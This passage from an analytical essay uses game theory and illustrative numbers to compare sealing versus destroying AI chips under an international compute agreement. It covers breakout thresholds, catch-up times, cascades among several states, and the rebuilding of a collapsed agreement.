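In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2016) asked under what conditions states would have little reason to rearm merely out of fear that an adversary might. A small game illustrates these conditions.

Suppose A must decide whether to hold (keep its seals intact) or break out, without knowing which B is choosing. There are four possible results for A, and each includes everything that follows, such as a late restart by whoever held:

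- R, if both hold
- T, if A breaks out alone
- P, if both break out
- S, if A holds while B breaks out

Assume that R is greater than T, so A would rather keep the agreement than break it against a partner that is keeping it. Assume also that P is greater than S, so if B is going to break out, A would rather start at the same time than start late. Let q be the probability that A assigns to a breakout by B. A's expected result from holding is (1 − q)R + qS, and from breaking out it is (1 − q)T + qP. Holding is better when

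(1 − q)R + qS > (1 − q)T + qP

(1 − q)(R − T) > q(P − S)

q < (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side of the last line is the threshold, q*. R − T is what A loses by breaking out when its partner would have complied, and P − S is what A loses by starting late. The larger P − S is, the less suspicion A needs before it breaks its seals.

If R = 10, T = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, then q* = 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, and A holds unless it thinks the chance that B will break out is at least two in three. If S is −10 instead, then q* = 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25, and A breaks out if it puts that chance at one in four or more. If A had no idea what B would do and put the chance at one half, it would hold in the first case and break out in the second.

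Most of the nuclear dispute is about S. Schell and Mazarr thought that a state that started late could catch up before it suffered much, which puts S close to P. Schelling and Waltz thought that the state in front would use its lead to stop the other from ever catching up, which puts S far below P. To see how S depends on delay, suppose that A loses two points for each month it starts behind B.

| Months behind | S | q* |
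|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.40 |
| 6 | −10 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −22 | 0.14 |

The cost per month is invented, but the table shows why the two camps could disagree about the same stockpile, because one imagined a delay of weeks and the other a delay that might never end.

A valuable lead also raises T, the payoff from breaking out alone. With S = −10, raising T from 6 to 9 lowers q* to 1/13, or about 0.08. If a late starter can catch up almost at once, T might be 3 and S might be 1, which raises q* to 0.88. Once T exceeds R, there is no threshold, and A breaks out even if it is sure that B will hold. Ford's weak state with a strong neighbour may be in that position.

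One party's low threshold can also make the other more suspicious. If A knows that B would break out on a one-in-four suspicion, then a crisis that could make B that suspicious gives A a reason to raise its own suspicion, q. B can work this out too. This is Schelling's race to rearm, and it starts far more easily from a threshold of 0.25 than from one of 0.67.

The game does not let A wait to see whether B breaks out. If inspectors report a broken seal within a day, A can hold now and restart tomorrow, which limits how much A loses by restarting late. But if B has a stock it could start within days, it could break out at almost any moment, which may raise q. If B had no chips, A would know that B must first spend months obtaining them. Sealed stocks could therefore make A more suspicious while also raising the level of suspicion it can tolerate. Which effect is larger depends on how good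 the inspectors are and how quickly the chips can start running.

### What changes with chips

A state's first nuclear weapons can destroy a rival's bomb factories on the day they are ready, but a newly trained AI system takes time to yield military or economic power, and the late starter may finish its own in the meantime. In the earlier example, B finished six weeks after A. At the invented rate of two points a month, that delay gives a q* of 0.57, a threshold that is fairly easy to meet. The parties to a chip agreement would also still have their nuclear weapons, unlike the states in Schelling's disarmed world. As long as those weapons work, a state that falls behind in AI can do great damage to any state that tries to conquer it.

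But catching up may be worth less in AI than in a nuclear race. A state with enough bombs to retaliate after an attack gains little from more, so a late starter has a fixed target to reach. AI may have no such target. If A's finished system speeds up work on its successor, A's lead could grow while B is still training, and S would fall by more than a steady amount each month. Gan's figure of 12 months for a decisive lead is an assumption, so A and B could use different figures. The state that believed leads were decisive would have the lower threshold, and its rival would have to worry about that whether or not the belief was correct.

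Scher and colleagues fear that a breakout to superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If A shares that fear, it sees T, P and S as about equally terrible, so P − S shrinks to zero, q* rises to 1, and A never has a reason to restart. If B knows this, A's sealed chips don't deter it, because B can break out without fearing that A will start a run in reply. Stocks can deter only if each government thinks the other would consider its own run safe enough to be worth starting. A government that takes the danger seriously would have to rely on stopping the first run, by pressure or sabotage, before it finished.

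Ford's point about motives applies more strongly to AI. A bomb loses much of its value when the rival has one too, but an AI system that cures diseases or runs factories is useful to its owner even if the neighbours have an equally good one. A government that wanted AI for growth, or to control its own population, would lose little of that benefit if B restarted. In the game, its payoffs T and P would both be higher than a nuclear planner would expect, and T might exceed R.

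Sealed chips are also easy targets, since each main party would have the other's register of locations. A state that planned a breakout could attack the other's sealed stock on the day it broke out, with missiles, sabotage or a cyber operation. It could put a data centre out of use for months by disabling only its power supply or cooling. A hall that draws as much electricity as a city would be much harder to bury than a nuclear warhead, and its power lines would still come from outside.

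The state that breaks out is exposed in the same way. Its running chips are also in known places, at least until it moves them, so a rival with good missiles may not need stored chips to respond. For such a rival, S depends more on how early it learns of the breakout than on how many chips it has kept. But attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war, so a threat to restart might be more believable than a threat to bomb.

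Restart times would be easier to equalise for chips than for warheads, because inspectors can see whether a chip is in a rack or a crate. Ford saw little hope of making states equally slow to rearm, because warhead designs are secret and each country's forces differ. An agreement on chips could require every party to store its surplus in warehouses away from any data centre with spare power, so that all of them would need months to restart. Each could still respond to a breakout, and none could get far ahead in a week. The arrangement would fail if one state secretly prepared a data hall, so inspectors would have to look for empty buildings with large power connections as well as for chips.

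## A worked example of the first breakout and who follows

Whether a government can safely wait when a rival breaks out depends on how far behind it would finish. The nuclear strategists mostly had to guess at that delay. For AI chips, it follows from the size of the forbidden run, the number of chips each state has or can make, and the time each needs to bring them into service. Nobody knows what those quantities would be in a real breakout, so the numbers here for states A and B are illustrative.

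### The run and the two states

In this example, the forbidden run uses 10^27 FLOP, about twice as much as the largest known run, which Epoch AI identified in mid-2026 as xAI's Grok 4. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes that an H100 runs at half its peak 8-bit speed, or about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, the run needs 10^12 chip-seconds. This is about 380,000 chip-months, which could be 380,000 chips for one month or 38,000 chips for ten.

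A has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents in sealed storage and B has 200,000. Unsealing them takes two months. If A and B have destroyed those chips instead, they must restart production, which takes 12 months because the agreement has idled the factories too. A can then make 50,000 new ones a month and B can make 10,000. A breaks out at month 0, and B notices and responds at full capacity at month 1. Neither attacks the other or backs down.

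### Both store, both destroy, or only one destroys

If both states have stored their chips, A has its million chips running at month 2. They do 380,000 chip-months of work in 0.38 months, or about 12 days, so A finishes at month 2.4. B has its chips running at month 3. It has a fifth as many chips as A, so it needs 1.9 months and finishes at month 4.9. A's lead is 2.5 months.

If both have destroyed their chips, new ones arrive gradually. A makes its first at month 12. If it puts each chip to work as soon as the chip leaves the factory, then after t months of production it has 50,000t chips running and has averaged half that number. It has therefore done 25,000t² chip-months of work, which reaches 380,000 at t = 3.9, so A finishes at month 15.9. B starts producing at month 13. Its total is 5,000t², which reaches 380,000 at t = 8.7, so B finishes at month 21.7, 5.8 months after A.

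The remaining combinations use the same finishing times.

| A's chips | B's chips | A finishes (months) | B finishes (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Stored | 2.4 | 4.9 | A leads by 2.5 |
| Destroyed | Destroyed | 15.9 | 21.7 | A leads by 5.8 |
| Stored | Destroyed | 2.4 | 21.7 | A leads by 19.3 |
| Destroyed | Stored | 15.9 | 4.9 | B leads by 11.0 |

If both sides destroy their chips, B has far more time to stop the run. After noticing the breakout, B has 14.9 months if A has to make new chips, compared with 1.4 months if A's chips were in storage. But destruction also gives the better chip producer a longer lead. A is five times as well equipped as B in either case, which puts it 1.5 months ahead when the chips already exist and 4.8 months ahead when both states have to build up from nothing.

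B fares worst when it has destroyed its chips and A has not. A's window is as short as it would be if both sides had stored their chips, and A's lead of 19.3 months is well beyond the 12 months that Gan supposes could be decisive. No government would knowingly agree to this, but it could happen if A forged its destruction certificates or if the agreed schedule had B destroy its chips first.

Destroying chips in matched batches would prevent the second of these, but destroying equal proportions creates another problem. Suppose each state has destroyed nine-tenths of its stock when A breaks out. A's remaining 100,000 chips finish the run at 5.8 months. B's remaining 20,000 would need 19 months on their own, so B restarts its factories and finishes at 17.3 months. A's lead is 11.5 months, about twice what it would be if both had destroyed everything, because A still has enough chips to finish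 without its factories and B does not. An agreement that destroyed most chips and left the rest in permitted use would carry the same risk.

It would work better if both states kept the same number of chips. If both cut their stocks to 100,000, A finishes at 5.8 months and B at 6.8, so the window is longer than with full storage and A's lead is only the month that B took to respond. But A would have to destroy 900,000 chips while B destroyed 100,000.

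### When the weaker state breaks out first

If B breaks out at month 0 and A responds at month 1, both with stored chips, A finishes at 3.4 months and B at 3.9, so B loses by 0.5 months. If both have destroyed their chips, A finishes at 16.9 months and B at 20.7, so B loses by 3.8 months. Under either policy, B has good reason not to break its seals or restart its idle factories, as long as A notices in time.

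With stored chips, A has about a month and a half to notice and respond before B would finish first, compared with 4.8 months if the chips are destroyed. Destruction therefore protects A better against slow inspectors, but only if B has destroyed its chips too. If only A has destroyed its stock, B, the weaker state, finishes at 3.9 months and A at 16.9, which gives B a lead of 13 months.

These results complicate the claim that stored chips deter a breakout when every party holds them. B's stock shortens A's lead but doesn't eliminate it, because A is larger and moves first. Whether A breaks out depends on how much it values a lead of two and a half months. The two-party game between A and B represented this kind of judgement as payoffs.

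### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. As before, A breaks out first, and every figure is in months. The storage columns leave out new chips, which would make little difference except in the last row.

| Change | Window, both stored | A's lead, both stored | Window, both destroyed | A's lead, both destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.5 | 15.9 | 5.8 |
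| Equal stocks of 600,000, unequal output | 2.6 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 5.8 |
| Equal stocks, equal output of 30,000 a month | 2.6 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsealing takes 12 months | 12.4 | 2.5 | 15.9 | 5.8 |
| Factories never stopped | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Factories dismantled, ten years to rebuild | 2.4 | 2.5 | 123.9 | 5.8 |
| Run ten times larger | 5.8 | 16.2 | 24.3 | 16.2 |

Equal stocks help B only while the chips exist. Once both states have destroyed their chips, the lead depends on how fast each can make new ones, and it shrinks to a month only if they can make them at the same rate.

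On these figures, keeping sealed chips in warehouses is the better option. If both states then need a year to build halls, the window grows to 12.4 months and the lead stays at 2.5 months. That is most of the delay that destruction provides, with less than half the lead. But if A has a secret hall and can start in two months while B needs 12, A's lead rises to 12.5 months, because each month's difference in restart time adds a month to the lead.

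The fifth row matters because the draft by Scher and colleagues lets factories keep making chips, as long as the new ones are tracked and monitored. If A's factories are running at 50,000 a month when it breaks out, destroying its stock delays it by only a month and a half. B would then gain very little extra time to react and would still be 5.8 months behind. Capping output at a low level would help, but a state that ignored the cap could still use its factories' full capacity.

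Dismantling the factories instead lengthens the window to the decade that Scher and colleagues have in mind. The table assumes that A and B rebuild at the same speed, but a 20% difference in rebuilding time, a couple of months on a one-year job, would be two years on a ten-year job. If A needed ten years and B twelve, A's lead would be about 30 months.

Storage keeps the lead short only if the weaker side has enough chips to finish the run fairly quickly, so it loses this advantage when the run is much larger. For a run of 10^28 FLOP, B's 200,000 chips would need 19 months, while A's million would need less than four. If B also restarted its factories, it would finish a little sooner, cutting the lead to 14.8 months.

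The formula for destroyed chips also relies on an optimistic assumption about how quickly new chips can be used. Epoch AI notes that delivered chips may take further time to install, and engineers may not be able to add thousands of machines to a run every week. If each state waited until it had the best-sized cluster before starting its run, A would finish at 17.5 months and B at 25.3, giving A a lead of 7.8 months.

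Finally, suppose A has kept a tenth of its stock, 100,000 chips, in secret halls where they can start at once. They finish the run in 3.8 months. If B learns of this only when the run is over, A's lead is the time B needs to do its own run, starting with no chips in operation. Storage is better for B here, because that time is 3.9 months if B has a sealed stock and 20.7 months if it has destroyed its chips.

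A smaller cache would help A less, and with fewer than about 24,000 chips, A would finish sooner by openly rebuilding its factories. A larger cache would be harder to conceal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the physical footprint and power draw of a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents reveal it. A would probably have to spread its cache over several sites, and the slower links between them would lengthen the run.

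### Real stocks and output

A's million sealed chips are a small stock by today's standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share at 72%, or roughly 12 million of that total, and China's at about 10%, or roughly 1.7 million.

The Chinese figure is very uncertain. In April 2026 *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counted chips from every source of supply and reached about 2.8 million. A colleague's estimate, based on what Chinese models need, was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk claimed only to be right to within a factor of ten. In October *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, from the Russian trade publication ServerNews, gave 4.6 million and a forecast of 8.8 million for 2027, citing research by the Institute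 for Progress, a Washington think tank.

These totals include chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, which the October report put at about a million. China could not unseal those in a breakout, because they would be in another state's storage. They are also some of its best chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented clusters make up a fifth of China's supply but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. An American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. If Washington enforces it, China will have less capacity abroad, and any capacity it builds at home instead would count towards its own sealed stock.

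The October estimate puts 3.6 million chips inside China, excluding the million it rents, and the United States has three to seven times as many, depending on the estimate. The invented ratio of five to one falls in that range. If the United States had sealed 12 million chips and China 1.7 million, and each could use all of them in one run of 10^27 FLOP, the American lead would be about 1.2 months, nearly all of it reaction time.

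They probably could not use all their chips in one run, because the chips must exchange data quickly and the largest known site in mid-2026 had about 700,000 H100-equivalents. China's sites are much smaller. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. If B could use only 70,000 of its chips while A used a million, B would finish at 8.4 months and A's lead would be 6 months. An agreement based only on national totals would not account for how many chips each country can use in one run.

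The invented output figures are less realistic. Broadcom's shipments of Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 were about 670,000 H100-equivalents a month, more than 13 times what A can make. Chinese output is much smaller. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The Institute for Progress estimates Chinese production at 1–2% of American production in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's factories.

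If A can make 670,000 chips a month and B can make 4% as many, then after both destroy their stocks, A finishes at 13.1 months and B at 18.3, a lead of 5.3 months. If B can make only 1% as many, the lead is 10.6 months. Destruction therefore lengthens the American lead on current figures too, and a Chinese government that did this calculation would probably prefer storage. These figures will soon be out of date, since Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

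This example counts chips designed in America as American output, though TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. If a crisis cut off Taiwan, the United States could make far fewer, while Huawei's separate and much weaker supply chain might keep going. A state can't restart AI chip production until it has advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and memory is a bottleneck for Huawei's chain. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of the high-bandwidth memory from the Chinese maker CXMT is usable. Twelve months may be too short for a country in that position to restart production.

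Undeclared chips are a bigger concern than a hidden tenth suggests. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total at the time. Industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. Many different firms bought these chips, so the government may not know where they all are. But a state that found 100,000 of them and didn't declare them would have a cache as large as A's in the example.

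### Granovetter's thresholds

B is only the first state that might follow A. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how one person's action can spread through a group whose members watch one another. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 are rioting. He then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody else joins.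 The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

The same thing can happen with five states, A to E, that hold sealed chips and restart once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others, respectively, have done so. A breaks out first, and the other four follow in order. If C's threshold is 3 instead of 2, only A and B restart, because C and D each need three earlier restarts and E needs four. This change raises the average threshold only from 2 to 2.2.

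Let F(r) be the number of states with a threshold of r or less. If r states have restarted by one step, F(r) will have restarted by the next, so the chain stops when F(r) = r. The number of restarted states goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the first case and 0, 1, 2 in the second, where it stops.

The count may not stay at two. If E restarts for an unrelated reason, such as a coup or a false report, the count reaches three, and C and D follow. Similarly, if A's threshold were 1 instead of 0 in the original chain, all five states would keep their seals, but a single accidental restart would still set off all the others. Thomas Schelling studied a closely related model, and *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* reports his main finding as being that the same group can have several resting points. So every party could observe an agreement for years, and a single mistake could still make it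 collapse.

A government trying to contain a breakout from a chip agreement should therefore look for the state whose restart would prompt the next state to restart. A security guarantee or a few months of shared intelligence might raise C's threshold by one. Persuading E, at the end of the chain, would achieve nothing if C and D had already restarted.

### Storage, destruction and the speed of a chain

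Thresholds depend partly on how long a state can safely wait. Suppose C has the same capacity as B, so it needs 3.9 months to finish with stored chips or 20.7 months if its chips were destroyed, and suppose it can tolerate finishing six months after A. With stored chips, A finishes at 2.4 months, so C must finish by month 8.4 and can wait until month 4.5 to decide. If one state restarted each month, C could see all the others restart before deciding. C has a high threshold in this case because its stored chips make it easy to catch up.

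If C thinks even a one-month lag would be dangerous, the result reverses, because C would have to start half a month before A did. Its threshold would then be effectively zero, and it would unseal its chips on a rumour. Sealed stocks can therefore steady an agreement among states that expect small leads to matter little, but speed its collapse among states that expect them to matter a lot.

Destroying the chips doesn't necessarily let C wait longer before following. A would finish at month 15.9, so C, with its six-month tolerance, would have to finish by month 21.9. To do that, it must begin reopening factories by month 1.2, when it has seen only A and B move. With a three-month tolerance, it would have to begin almost two months before A. A weak producer that has destroyed its chips may therefore decide sooner than one that has stored them. But its decision commits it to less, because C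 would spend the next year repairing production lines and could stop before it had trained anything.

Destroying chips slows the whole chain by an amount that depends on what each state responds to. The table gives the month each of the five states gets its first chips running, if each takes a month to notice the state before it.

| What sets off the next state | Chips stored | Chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
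| The previous state starts preparing | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| The previous state's chips start running | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 12, 25, 38, 51, 64 |

If governments wait for a restart before responding, destroying chips instead of storing them lengthens the cascade from just over a year to more than five years, and diplomats have 13 months between one state and the next. If governments respond to the first sign of activity at a factory, destruction delays the whole cascade by ten months but leaves the gaps between states at one month. An agreement could affect which happens. For example, it could give inspectors continuous access to idle factories, so that a government could see that its neighbour was still a year away from running anything.

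Destruction also removes some states from the chain. The United States and China have most of the world's chips, but the remaining 18% comes to about 3 million H100-equivalents. If chips were stored, a state with just 1% of the world's stock would have about 170,000 and could complete the run 2.2 months after unsealing them. In Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the capacity in large clusters, but with stored chips a marginal share may be enough. Most such states cannot make advanced chips, so once they had destroyed theirs, they could not follow another state's breakout, whatever their threshold. The same applies to countries that host rented data centres, such as those in Southeast Asia.

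Granovetter's model leaves out two things that matter for states. It considers how many others have acted but not which ones, though C might ignore three small neighbours and respond at once to B. In its simple version, nobody who has joined ever leaves, so A cannot back down and reseal its halls. Both omissions probably make the model less reliable for slow cascades than for fast ones. Few governments would have time to reverse course in a six-month cascade, but over five years A might give up its run or change its government before the third state had made a chip.

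## A worked example of an agreement rebuilt and broken again

In the first example neither A nor B backed down, so every breakout ended in a finished run. Real governments would use the window to try to stop the run, and they would sometimes succeed. Destroying the chips instead of storing them gives governments more time. The amount of extra time depends on whether the agreement is the parties' first or second, because a collapse leaves them with working factories, new models and less trust in each other's promises.

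### Counting breakouts until one succeeds

Suppose outsiders have roughly a one-in-ten chance of making A stop in each month of a breakout. If we model this as a constant rate of 0.1 a month, a breakout with a window of W months runs to completion with probability exp(−0.1 × W). In the first example, the window was 2.4 months if both states had stored their chips and 15.9 months if both had destroyed them, so the chance of completion is 0.79 with storage and 0.20 with destruction.

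If every breakout attempt has the same chance of being completed, the average number of attempts up to and including the first completed one is 1 divided by that chance, or 1.3 with storage and 4.9 with destruction. If someone attempts a breakout every five years on average under either policy, the first completed one comes after about 6 years with storage and about 25 with destruction.

Storage could do as well as destruction only if it made breakouts rarer by a factor of exp(0.1 × (15.9 − 2.4)), or about 3.9. That would mean one attempt every 19 years instead of every five. The two windows affect this factor only through their difference. If B needs a month to notice the breakout and nobody can press A before then, the chances of completion rise to 0.87 with storage and 0.23 with destruction, but the factor stays at 3.9.

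Those who argue that sealed stocks deter breakouts claim an effect of this kind, but they have not said how large it is. Nobody has measured it, since no state has ever sealed its AI chips under such an agreement. If Schelling was right about hair-trigger mobilization plans, sealed stocks might even make breakouts more common.

Sealed stocks might also help after a breakout has begun, because A may back down when it sees B powering up its halls. If breakouts were equally common under both policies, this pressure would have to raise the reversal rate from 0.1 to about 0.66 a month for storage to match destruction. That would be a large effect for one threat, though perhaps possible if A broke out assuming B would do nothing.

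Gan uses the same kind of formula for the chance that monitors discover a secret breakout before it succeeds. In the paper's main example, a 32% chance of discovery within 12 months is just enough to deter the follower, but a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. An agreement can therefore give its parties enough reason to comply, even though it would probably fail if one of them tried to break out anyway. The break-even calculation compares the benefit of fewer breakout attempts under storage with the benefit of fewer successful ones under destruction.

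It leaves out the harm done by failed attempts. At a rate of 0.1 a month, the average breakout lasts 2.1 months with storage and 8.0 months with destruction before A finishes or abandons it. Eight months of threats and sabotage between nuclear-armed states could do great damage even if A eventually gives up.

### The second agreement

Now suppose A and B have both completed their runs. Neither system is decisive, but both governments dislike what they have seen, and two years later they sign a rebuilt agreement with the same limits. They must again decide what to do with their chips.

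Under the first agreement, a state that had destroyed its chips needed 12 months to reopen its idle factories. By the second signing, the production lines have been running for some time. The machines work, suppliers are delivering and the staff are in place. If the new agreement stops the lines, restarting them might take three months. A then needs another 3.9 months of production to finish the run, as before, so its window is 6.9 months.

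| | Stored | Destroyed, first agreement | Destroyed, second agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's window (months) | 2.4 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Chance the run is completed | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average breakouts up to the first completed one | 1.3 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| How much rarer storage must make breakouts | – | 3.9 times | 1.6 times |

Storage now needs to make breakouts only about 1.6 times rarer to do as well as destruction. Someone who found a fourfold reduction hard to believe might find this one plausible.

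The three-month restart time is a guess, and it would grow the longer the lines stood idle, as staff left and suppliers turned to other customers. If it grew to six months, the break-even would be 2.1, and at 12 months it would be back at 3.9. Destroying chips would therefore gain the least time in the first year or two of a rebuilt agreement, when the parties trust each other least.

### What a collapse leaves behind

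Two years of production would give A another 1.2 million chips and B another 240,000. This makes little difference under storage, because A spends most of its window unsealing chips, and doubling its stock shortens the window only from 2.4 to 2.2 months. The danger is that some of the new chips go unregistered, since the inspectors who were present when A declared its first stock were not there to count chips made during the collapse. If A hides a tenth of its new chips, those 120,000 can finish the run in 3.2 months by themselves. The break-even then falls to about 1.1, and destroying the declared chips achieves almost nothing.

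How much a state could hide is disputed. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes an estimate that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing capacity that the leading developers had before the deal. With one-thirtieth of its original million chips, A would need more than 11 months for the run, which is slower than reopening the factories. But that estimate concerns a first deal, before any collapse has given states a period without inspectors. What outsiders can detect is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their figure, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on a single analysis. A could divide its 120,000 chips among a dozen such sites, or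 among more and smaller ones.

Trained models survive too, so A would gain little by repeating its first run and would probably try to train a stronger one. If that took ten times as much computation, the windows would be 5.8 months with storage and 15.3 with destruction, and the break-even would rise to 2.6.

Better training methods have the opposite effect. Two years of research at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite would cut the computation for a given result to a ninth. A run ten times as ambitious would then need only slightly more computation than the original, and the break-even would return to about 1.6. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. They add that inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third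 as large each year to keep the same protection. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s in the first agreement would have to fall to about two H100s in an agreement signed two years after a collapse.

Research done mostly by AI systems could change the problem more radically. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a party could gain a big advantage almost at once by using software techniques that everyone knew about but had agreed not to use. One secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week. In a breakout that fast, it would hardly matter whether the parties had stored or destroyed their surplus chips, provided the violator still had enough chips in permitted use.

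Staff would also have recent practice, so engineers who unsealed a million chips during the first breakout might do it in one month the next time. That would cut the window with storage to 1.4 months and raise the break-even to 1.7. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research their draft would ban, few enough for inspectors to interview. If the agreement collapsed, more people would learn to do it, and some would have worked in secret.

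Ageing does not clearly favour either policy. Suppose one in ten sealed chips becomes unusable each year. After five years, A has 590,000 working chips and B has 118,000. A's window is then only slightly longer, at 2.6 months, but its lead grows from 2.5 months to 3.6 because B had fewer chips to spare. A rebuilt agreement that kept the old stocks would give B less protection each year unless it allowed replacements.

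Trust in the seals would probably suffer most. Suppose B's government began the first agreement thinking two views equally likely: that sealed stocks keep the chance of a breakout to 5% a year, or that the chance is 20% whatever the parties store. A breakout in the third year is nearly three times as likely on the second view, so B should now give the first only about one chance in four. The breakout also lends some support to the other side of the argument, because B did restart its chips, and A can no longer suppose that the threat was a bluff.

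The threat to restart might also be more believable under a second agreement, because A and B would already have any safety research they did during the first. In one of Gan's cases, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause.

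But the two states might also have become more alike, since B has built its own model and may have copied much of A's. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind but with as much computing capacity as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up in secret, compared with 12 months for the weaker follower in the main example. Deterring this stronger follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the paper's assumed monitoring cost, neither country would accept the agreement. If the collapse had narrowed the gap between A and B, a second agreement could be harder to start than the first.

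### Terms for the rebuilt agreement

A and B could seal their chips again, destroy them, close the factories, or destroy the chips gradually in matched steps. The next table uses the original stocks of 1,000,000 and 200,000 and leaves out hidden chips and better methods. A again breaks out first, and B responds a month later. "Closed" means the factories need 12 months to reopen, as under the first agreement.

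| Terms | A's window (months) | A's lead (months) | Chance of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the chips, factories open or closed | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| Destroy half of each stock | 2.8 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| Destroy nine-tenths of each stock | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.61 |
| Destroy all chips, factories ready to reopen | 6.9 | 5.8 | 0.50 |
| Destroy all chips, factories closed | 15.9 | 5.8 | 0.20 |

Closing the factories does little while sealed chips are available, because A can finish the run before any new chips arrive, but it matters a great deal once the parties have destroyed their stocks. Factories are harder to give up than chips, though, because the most advanced ones also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, and some are in places that neither A nor B controls.

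Gradual destruction is safer for B than it was under the first agreement. When the factories needed a year to reopen, destroying nine-tenths of each stock left A with a lead of 11.5 months. With a three-month restart, B can replace its chips sooner, and A's lead never exceeds about six months at any stage. Each state must destroy the same proportion of its stock at each step. If each destroyed 200,000 chips instead, B would have none left and A would have 800,000, giving A a lead of about 10 months. Proportional steps would also let the parties stop and inspect each other after every batch, but most of the gain in time comes at the end. Destroying the first half of both stocks lengthens the window by less than two weeks.

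*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the Plan A writers, ranks the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. It supports keeping the chips and letting computing capacity grow under a deal, while preparing in advance for "mutually assured compute destruction" so that the chips would be easy to destroy later. The switches that Scher and colleagues considered would be one way to do this. If B could disable A's chips within a day, A's window would no longer depend on what was in storage. After a collapse, though, each state would have reason to look for a way round the other's switch.

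### Why a party may refuse destruction

Someone who counts only completed breakouts would still prefer destruction in the second agreement, unless storage deterred at least a third of the attempts. B's government may judge differently, because it cares how far behind it would be. Its expected lag in any given breakout is the chance of completion multiplied by A's lead.

Under the first agreement, this came to 2.0 months with storage and 1.2 with destruction, so B had reason to choose destruction if it thought breakouts equally likely under both. Under the second, storage still gives 2.0 months, but destruction gives 2.9. B would now prefer to keep its chips even if storage made breakouts somewhat more common. Its preference has changed because it expects another collapse and knows that A can replace its chips five times as fast, not because it has become more aggressive or less afraid of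 AI.

A has less to fear, because it would still finish well ahead if B broke out first. A can therefore sincerely propose destroying the chips to gain time, and B can see the proposal as an attempt to make the contest depend again on chip manufacturing, where A is strongest. In its nuclear negotiations, Iran insisted on keeping centrifuges partly because it similarly did not want to depend on promises.

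A may take B's refusal as evidence that B is planning for the end of the agreement. If A then insists on keeping its own chips too, both will have prepared for a collapse that neither wants. Equal production, or a promise from other states to supply B with chips if A broke out, would do more to change B's answer than a stronger seal.

Many people who study such deals expect them to fail. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the plan's argument against a permanent pause, which is that the pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and the race might resume in worse political conditions. Before destroying any chips, a government that believed this would want to know what it would have left immediately after the collapse.

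### Punishment followed by renewed cooperation

Economists have studied cooperation that repeatedly breaks down and resumes without having failed. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a cartel whose firms agree to limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean either that another firm cheated or that demand was weak.

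The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then resume the agreed limits. A firm that secretly produces more earns extra profit at once but makes a price war more likely. The cartel holds when, for each firm, the expected loss from the price war just balances the gain from producing a little more.

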